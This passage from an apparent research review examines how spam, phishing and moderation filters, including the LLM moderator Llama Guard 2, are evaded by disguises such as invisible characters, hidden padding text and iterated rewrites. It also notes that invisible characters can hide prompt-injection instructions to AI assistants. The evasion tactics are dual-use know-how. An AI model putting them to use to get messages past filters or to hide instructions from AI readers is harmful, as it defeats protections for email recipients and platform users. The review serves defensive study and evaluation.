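Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, tested how well phishing detectors work when emails change but the training data doesn't. They trained detectors on older phishing emails, on versions written by language models, or on both. Their best detector, trained on the older emails, caught 98% of the versions written by language models, slightly more than it caught of the older ones. But the paper's figures imply that the share of genuine mail it wrongly flagged rose from about 2% to about 18% when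 the mail changed.

Training only on new material may let old tricks work again. A simpler detector trained only on machine-written phishing caught 45% of the older emails. When trained on both kinds, it caught 92% of a test set containing both. A service that retrains on newly caught messages should therefore keep its old examples in the training data. The test emails were fixed, so the results don't show how the detectors would handle phishing rewritten to evade them.

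Retraining also helps less when spammers change their disguises more often. If a service needs two days to collect examples of a new disguise and retrain, a disguise used for ten days works for 20% of that time, while one used for three days works for two-thirds of it. The service can retrain only on spam that someone has caught or reported, so a disguise that nobody notices never enters the training data.

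### Several classifiers, and people for doubtful cases

An ensemble helps only if its classifiers make different mistakes. If two classifiers each miss 20% of disguised messages independently, blocking every message that either one flags reduces the misses to 4%. It also increases false alarms. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, together they wrongly flag almost 2%.

In practice, different filters' mistakes overlap. In the tests by Jian and colleagues, about 75% of the final rewrites beat the moderator they were developed against, and about half beat a different one. Using both moderators together would therefore have let through between about a quarter and a half of the rewrites. That is a useful reduction, but it assumes the attacker prepared for only one of the two. An attacker who can test messages against the pair would look for wording that beats both. The ensemble's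 weak results on two datasets in Zeng and colleagues' fraud tests are another reason for caution.

Sending uncertain cases to people is another way to avoid relying on one decision. Suppose the naive Bayes filter blocks messages at spam odds of 20 to 1 or higher and sends those between 4 to 1 and 20 to 1 to a reviewer. The padded spam at 5 to 1 goes to a person, who will easily recognise it. But one more reassuring word lowers its odds to 2.5 to 1, and it passes without review.

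Tests can miss this weakness because many attacking programs stop as soon as the classifier changes its decision. The propaganda sentence in BODEGA passed with only 55% confidence, so a human reviewer might well have seen it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who is unsure of the exact threshold has reason to keep going until the message looks as innocent as possible, as their simulated attackers did.

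Review also takes time. If 1% of a million messages fall in the uncertain range and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviewers need about 83 hours. An attacker can add to this work by sending many messages that fall in that range.

### What a fair test requires

A filter tested only on attacks designed for other models can look much more robust than it is. In Furniturewala and Zubiaga's experiments on Llama Guard 2, Meta's moderation model, ToxiGen posts altered to fool BERT or RoBERTa misled the model only 15% and 8% of the time, respectively. When they aimed the same kind of attack at Llama Guard 2 itself, it succeeded on 80% of posts.

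A fair test therefore needs an attacker who knows the defence and can revise messages against the complete system. Real spammers rarely know this much, but details leak, and a defence that relies on attackers' ignorance may then fail without warning.

Researchers should also report how many tries the test gives an attacker. With spelling repair, the logistic regression filter let through 6% of disguised emails. If each new version of an email independently had a 6% chance of getting through, an attacker with twelve tries would succeed at least once about 52% of the time (1 − 0.94^12). It would then be accurate to say either that the filter stops 94% of attempts or that it stops about half of attackers who try twelve times.

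Altered messages must also keep their meaning, and the test must report the false-alarm rate. The cleanest approach is to fix that rate in advance, as Zhang and colleagues did. A test of several models should report the rate for each, because a defence can sharply increase false alarms with only one model, as InjectDefuser did.

The experiments meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Defence | Attacker knew of it | Limit on the attacker | Meaning | False alarms |
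| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling repair (Kulal and colleagues) | No | Cap on letter changes; about 70 to 140 tries per email | Cap on changes, no readers | Can be calculated |
| Non-negative weights (Fleshman and colleagues) | Yes | Could only add words | Original text remains | Can be calculated |
| Choice of words (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | 20 changed words | Not checked | Fixed at 1% |
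| Switching off heads (Furniturewala and Zubiaga) | No | Ten rounds of changes | Not checked with readers | Hidden in overall accuracy |

The two defences tested against an informed attacker are both for simple filters that count words. For the neural classifiers that have largely replaced these filters, the best published gains come from tests in which the attackers didn't know what defence they faced. RETVec's results come from Gmail, where real spammers were free to react, but nobody controlled how many attempts they made or recorded how hard they tried.

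## Records from live services and accounts from their users

People trying to get past a live service's filter have their own goals, money and patience, which no laboratory test fully reproduces. Email companies and social platforms publish some records of what their filters caught, and researchers have asked users how and why they get around moderation. The records cover far more messages than any experiment, but most come from the company that runs the filter, which can count what it caught much more easily than what it missed.

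### A campaign that split words with invisible characters

In September 2026, Microsoft described a phishing campaign that offered business loans and lines of credit. The senders put an invisible character in the middle of financial words. Recipients saw ordinary words, but a filter searching for one of them would find only two fragments.

Microsoft's researchers found the campaign while searching for prompt injection in email, because attackers can use the same invisible characters to hide instructions to an AI assistant. The first version of their search rule flagged every message that contained such a character, including harmless mail with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. After the researchers excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches came from email security products, mailbox providers and people testing or forwarding messages for research. There were few enough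 of these harmless matches for a new attack to stand out.

The rule matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday, February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The count had been low throughout the previous week too, so the jump isn't explained by the fact that the campaign stopped almost completely on weekends. Matches peaked at 2.37 million on February 26. Weekday matches had fallen by roughly 80% by late March, and they dropped sharply again after May 15.

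The security company Fortra had documented the campaign before the senders adopted invisible characters, and it continued past May, after they had stopped using them. Microsoft's dates therefore cover only the campaign's use of that trick. A count based on a single trick can fall almost to zero while the same people keep sending the same kind of mail.

### How the other layers did

More than 99% of the messages triggered layers of Microsoft's filter that didn't depend on detecting the invisible characters. These layers include checks on the reputation of the sender, the sending network and the links, as well as authentication checks, brand-impersonation detection and machine-learning classifiers. The filter can also take a picture of a message and read the visible text. If the 99% held on the peak day, at most about 23,700 of that day's 2.37 million messages got past these layers. The rule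 for invisible characters may have caught some of those. Microsoft doesn't report how many reached an inbox.

This is better evidence than most companies publish, because the rule found the messages independently of the other layers, so Microsoft could use them to check those layers. But the rule found only messages with the invisible characters, so the 99% doesn't apply to phishing in general.

The figure also doesn't show how well the disguise worked against the classifiers that read the text. If three layers each missed 20% of phishing emails independently, together they would catch 99.2%. If a disguise got every email past one layer, the other two would still catch 96%, so the combined figure can be high even when the text classifier is weak.

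The senders also weakened the reputation checks by mailing through ActiveCampaign, a marketing platform with many legitimate customers. About 98.5% of the messages carried sender addresses in the platform's format, and most had no direct link to the senders' domains because the platform replaces links with its own tracking links. The campaign would have looked more like ordinary marketing to a filter that checks where mail comes from.

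ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that it had tested the trick on its own moderation system, which gave messages the same verdict with or without the invisible characters. It said the system also treats heavy use of the characters as suspicious. Even if the system already worked this way in February, the platform still delivered millions of these messages. Normalisation only makes a disguised message as easy to judge as a plain one, and a plain loan offer can look like the advertising that such platforms exist to send. In its statement, ActiveCampaign didn't say how many accounts or messages it stopped.

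### When a disguise gives the sender away

The invisible characters also helped the defenders, because legitimate mail almost never contains them except in the three flags. About 96% of the messages the rule matched came from the campaign's finance-themed senders, and most of the rest came from security products and mailbox providers.

How useful such a rule is depends on whether phishers are using the trick. Before February 9, almost all matches were harmless, so blocking every match would have stopped very little phishing. If harmless matches stayed at about 21,000 a day, they made up less than 2% of all matches on February 9 and less than 1% at the peak, so the same rule was then matching mostly phishing.

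Microsoft recommends checking for invisible characters in combination with other signs, such as the senders' names. The campaign used hundreds of disposable domains, but the 20 busiest on the first day were built from the same 28 words. The campaign's weekly schedule was another sign. A sender can easily stop using invisible characters, whereas changing the domains, the schedule and the mailing platform takes more work.

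### A million padded emails

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (July 2026) reports more than a million phishing emails since April that promised expiring rewards, points or gift cards. Each also contained harmless text that the recipient couldn't see, such as a random story or project notes.

Padding spam with innocent words is an old trick, and its main drawback is that the padding makes an advertisement look strange. Hiding the padding from the recipient avoids this. Barracuda mentions a 20-word lure combined with a hidden 400-word story. The lure would make up less than 5% of the text the filter receives but all of the text the recipient sees. Language models can write a new story for every email, which makes it harder to recognise one message as a copy of another.

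The million emails are ones that Barracuda detected. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor nevertheless has the title *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), which turns a count of detections into a count of failures. Barracuda's report doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, because the share caught is

caught / (caught + missed)

and Barracuda gives only the first number. If it missed 10,000 such emails, it caught 99% of them. If it missed another million, it caught half.

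A company can't count harmful messages that nobody recognised. It learns of some misses when recipients report them, but a person who believed the message has no reason to report it. An increase in detections could mean more attacks, more customers or a better detector.

Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* examines emails that customers reclassified over about a month in 2025. This sample comes closer to the filter's own mistakes, but it isn't typical of all mail. Hidden content was much more common in the spam and phishing than in the legitimate mail. It is a weaker warning sign than the invisible characters, though, because legitimate marketing emails also hide things such as tracking images and alternative layouts for phones.

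Cisco Talos calls the effect of hidden text on email security "underexplored", but it gives an example from a live system. Hidden French words in an English phishing email misled the part of Microsoft's filter that identifies a message's language. This one email shows that the weakness exists, but not how often it matters.

Microsoft, Barracuda and Cisco all sell email protection, and none of the three reports includes an outside check of its figures. Afane and colleagues sent known phishing emails to Gmail accounts, which is one model for such a check, but their test used hundreds of old emails, while these campaigns sent millions of new ones.

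### Error rates for automated moderation

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires social platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. On TikTok, automated systems made 94.1% of removals in the EU in the first half of 2026 without human review, according to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

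Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template with three measures. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. Precision is the share of removed posts that really broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system removed. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results, which cover the second half of 2025:

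| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
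| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |

The last column isn't in the platforms' reports. It follows from the other three measures, provided that all three describe the same set of posts. If v is the share of those posts that broke the rules, then

1 − accuracy = v × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

Inside the square brackets are the posts wrongly left up and the posts wrongly removed, both counted per rule-breaking post. For TikTok, this gives

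0.082 = v × (0.062 + 0.938 × 0.024 / 0.976) ≈ v × 0.085

so v is about 96%. That can't be a sample of everything people post. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, the videos that TikTok removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 were only about 0.5% of uploads.

TikTok's set looks more like posts it had already removed. Social Media Today reports that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, the same number as the recall in the table. TikTok's "recall" therefore seems to be the share of removals that were automatic, which doesn't depend on how many rule-breaking videos TikTok missed.

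The wording of the EU template may have encouraged this. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) notes that the template requires "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". Nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone, because it excludes the posts the filter missed.

Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube (for users' content) seem to have counted ordinary posts as well, and they reported the four lowest recall figures in the table. A platform may report lower recall than another because it measured recall more honestly. Facebook's system caught about half of the rule-breaking posts, yet its accuracy rounds to 100% because such posts are rare.

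YouTube's 0.15% is hard to take literally. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on users' content on its own initiative. If automated systems had taken all of them, the published precision and recall would imply

30 million × 0.864 / 0.0015 ≈ 17 billion

rule-breaking items in six months, or about 36 for each of YouTube's monthly users in the EU. YouTube probably calculated recall in some other way. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of posts, because a system with its precision and recall would be right at least 88% of the time even in the worst case. They may be averages over different kinds of content.

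Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but its figure for the second half was 91.8%. Its moderation may have got worse, or the new template may have changed what TikTok counted.

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public database in which platforms must record individual moderation decisions. YouTube reported 30 million actions that it took on users' content on its own initiative, but the database contains about 170,000 of them. X labelled almost all of its decisions in the database as manual, although it apparently made them on the day the content appeared. Earlier work found that many platforms don't clearly explain how they compile their statistics, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

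The three measures also don't separate disguised posts from plain ones, so they can't show how well moderation catches the disguised ones. A platform could get better at catching plain violations and worse at catching disguised ones without any change in its published recall.

### Why removed posts can't reveal what was missed

Counts of removed and reinstated videos don't show what share of rule-breaking videos a platform catches. Business Cafe reports that TikTok removed about 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated about 8.4 million, or 4.8%. If the reinstated videos were the only wrongful removals, the other 167 million were removed correctly. TikTok would then have caught 95% of violations if nine million rule-breaking videos stayed up, but only half if 167 million did.

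Even the 4.8% isn't an error rate. Many people never appeal, so the true share of wrongful removals could be higher. The figure also isn't directly comparable with TikTok's precision in the EU, which implies that 2.4% of automated removals were wrong. The two figures cover different regions and periods, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose using appeals and user reports to calculate minimum error rates instead of estimates. Each successful appeal identifies at least one wrongful removal, assuming that the second reviewer judged the same evidence by the same standard. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the decisions, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform that had promised an error rate of 3% has missed its target, unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves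 mistakes. People who appeal aren't typical, but that can only make the true number of errors higher than the minimum.

User reports set a limit on recall in the same way. If a platform removes a million posts and later confirms 140,000 others that users reported, its recall is at most

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 140,000) ≈ 88%

even if every removal was correct. This works only if the million includes every way in which the platform removes such posts. The true recall could be far lower, since nobody may have noticed the other violations. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no platform's data, so it remains unclear how often these limits would be tight enough to be useful.

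Such limits need a target that the platform set in advance, which the DSA doesn't require. The DSA doesn't define accuracy either, so a platform could measure it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal. It could then raise its published accuracy just by rejecting more appeals.

Users contested about 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to European Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. These percentages are high partly because people tend to contest the decisions that look most clearly wrong.

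Most appeals concern posts that a platform removed, but Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, also accepts disputes about posts left up. User reports also reveal harmful posts that filters missed, and they supplied the messages in *EvoHarmBench*. Such disputes and reports depend on somebody noticing a post and objecting to it. Members of a closed group are unlikely to object to coded posts they share among themselves.

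To estimate how many violations it missed, a platform has to have people check a random sample of the posts it left up. Because violations are rare, the sample must be large. If reviewers found ten violations in 10,000 posts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 per 10,000. Reviewers can also overlook disguised violations, so even a large sample will undercount the best-hidden ones.

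### People who disguise permitted speech

In the cases so far, the people using disguises have mostly been criminals. On TikTok and other platforms, many ordinary users also replace or respell words they expect to trigger a filter, a practice known as algospeak.

Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about avoiding moderation for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). The creators tried to predict how the software would classify their videos, and changed words to avoid restrictions they considered unjustified. They also had to keep the videos easy for their intended audience to find. They described moderation as inconsistent, blind to context and biased against marginalised groups.

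Wrongful restrictions can also cost creators money. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes algospeak as a response to "shadowbanning", creators' term for what they believe is a platform quietly showing their posts to fewer people. At the time, only accounts with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views could join TikTok's fund for paying creators. A creator who expects a plain word to reduce a video's audience therefore has a financial reason to disguise the word, even if the rules allow it.

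Creators often can't tell whether moderation is the reason a video gets few views. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) explains that TikTok's recommendation system can enforce moderation decisions by not showing a video to a general audience. The system may also learn by itself to show fewer videos from LGBTQ+ creators because they resemble earlier videos that attracted hostile reactions. Many users call all of this "the algorithm". A video can also do badly because few people were interested in it.

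Interviews are therefore good evidence of what creators believe and why they change their language, but not of how often a filter is wrong or whether the new spelling helps. The study by Steen and colleagues had 19 participants, too few to show how common the practice is. All three papers date from 2024 or earlier, before platforms gave large language models much of their moderation work. Those models may handle context better, but creators may not change their habits until they trust the models.

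Platforms' published error rates don't reflect this drawback of moderation, because when a creator changes a word or drops a subject to avoid removal, there is no removal to appeal or count as a false alarm.

Algospeak also makes coded spelling weaker evidence that a post is harmful, because harmless posts use it too. In an invented example, 1% of 100,000 posts are harmful, and 30% of the harmful posts and 3% of the harmless ones use coded spelling. That makes 300 harmful posts with coded spelling and 2,970 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the posts with coded spelling are harmful, even though harmful posts are ten times as likely to use it. A filter that removed every post with coded spelling would remove about ten harmless posts for each harmful one.

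In Microsoft's records, by contrast, about 96% of the messages with invisible characters belonged to the phishing campaign, because honest senders almost never use them. Before treating a disguise as a warning sign, a service has to find out how often honest people use it, and check again when habits change. Punishing algospeak could also confirm users' fears and lead them to invent new codes.

### What fraud researchers rarely measure

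Banks and payment companies publish much less about their models' mistakes than social platforms do, so outsiders depend largely on research papers. Gabani's July 2026 audit covers what 49 sources report about using language models in practice. Of these sources, 18 concern fraud and investigations, 14 moderation, and 17 wider problems such as prompt injection.

None of the 18 fraud sources gave a clear figure for the time or cost of each decision. None tested calibration, which is whether a model's probabilities match reality, so that about 80% of the payments it gives an 80% chance of being fraudulent are fraudulent. Most did not test the model against people trying to fool it. Three sources included evidence from human reviewers or users, and most reported only how well a model did on a fixed dataset.

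These omissions matter because a model that does well in tests can still be too slow, too expensive or too poorly calibrated to use. A model that needs many seconds for each decision, as GPT-5 did on phishing sites, can't score card payments in time. The rarer fraud is, the more a company spends on checks for each fraudulent payment. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and each check costs one cent, the company spends ten dollars per fraudulent payment, whether or not the model catches it. If the model's scores aren't calibrated, the company also can't rely on a blocking threshold based on costs.

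The moderation papers were somewhat better, with four of the 14 giving evidence on speed, cost or efficiency. In one live experiment that Gabani cites, engineers used a large model to train a smaller, faster one for livestreams. Views of unwanted streams fell by 6% to 8% compared with a control group. This result is more useful than a count of removals because it measures what people saw.

Gabani acknowledges several limits to the audit. One person chose and coded all the sources, and searched specifically for moderation systems in use but made no equally targeted search for the speed and cost of fraud models, so some of the gap between the two fields could come from the search. The audit also includes little on how banks score card payments, because most published work on language models and fraud comes from universities and telecoms.

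Companies may have measured all of these things but kept the results private, because publishing them could help fraudsters. Gabani suggests adapting the way security researchers disclose software flaws, so that companies could report speed, cost and failures without revealing how to exploit the failures.

Some newer papers include the missing measurements. In July 2026, after finishing the main count, Gabani found one with calibrated probabilities and another with a 20-second time limit. Neither system decides whether a payment is fraudulent. The first was tested on picking out names and similar items in text, and the second writes documents for payment disputes.
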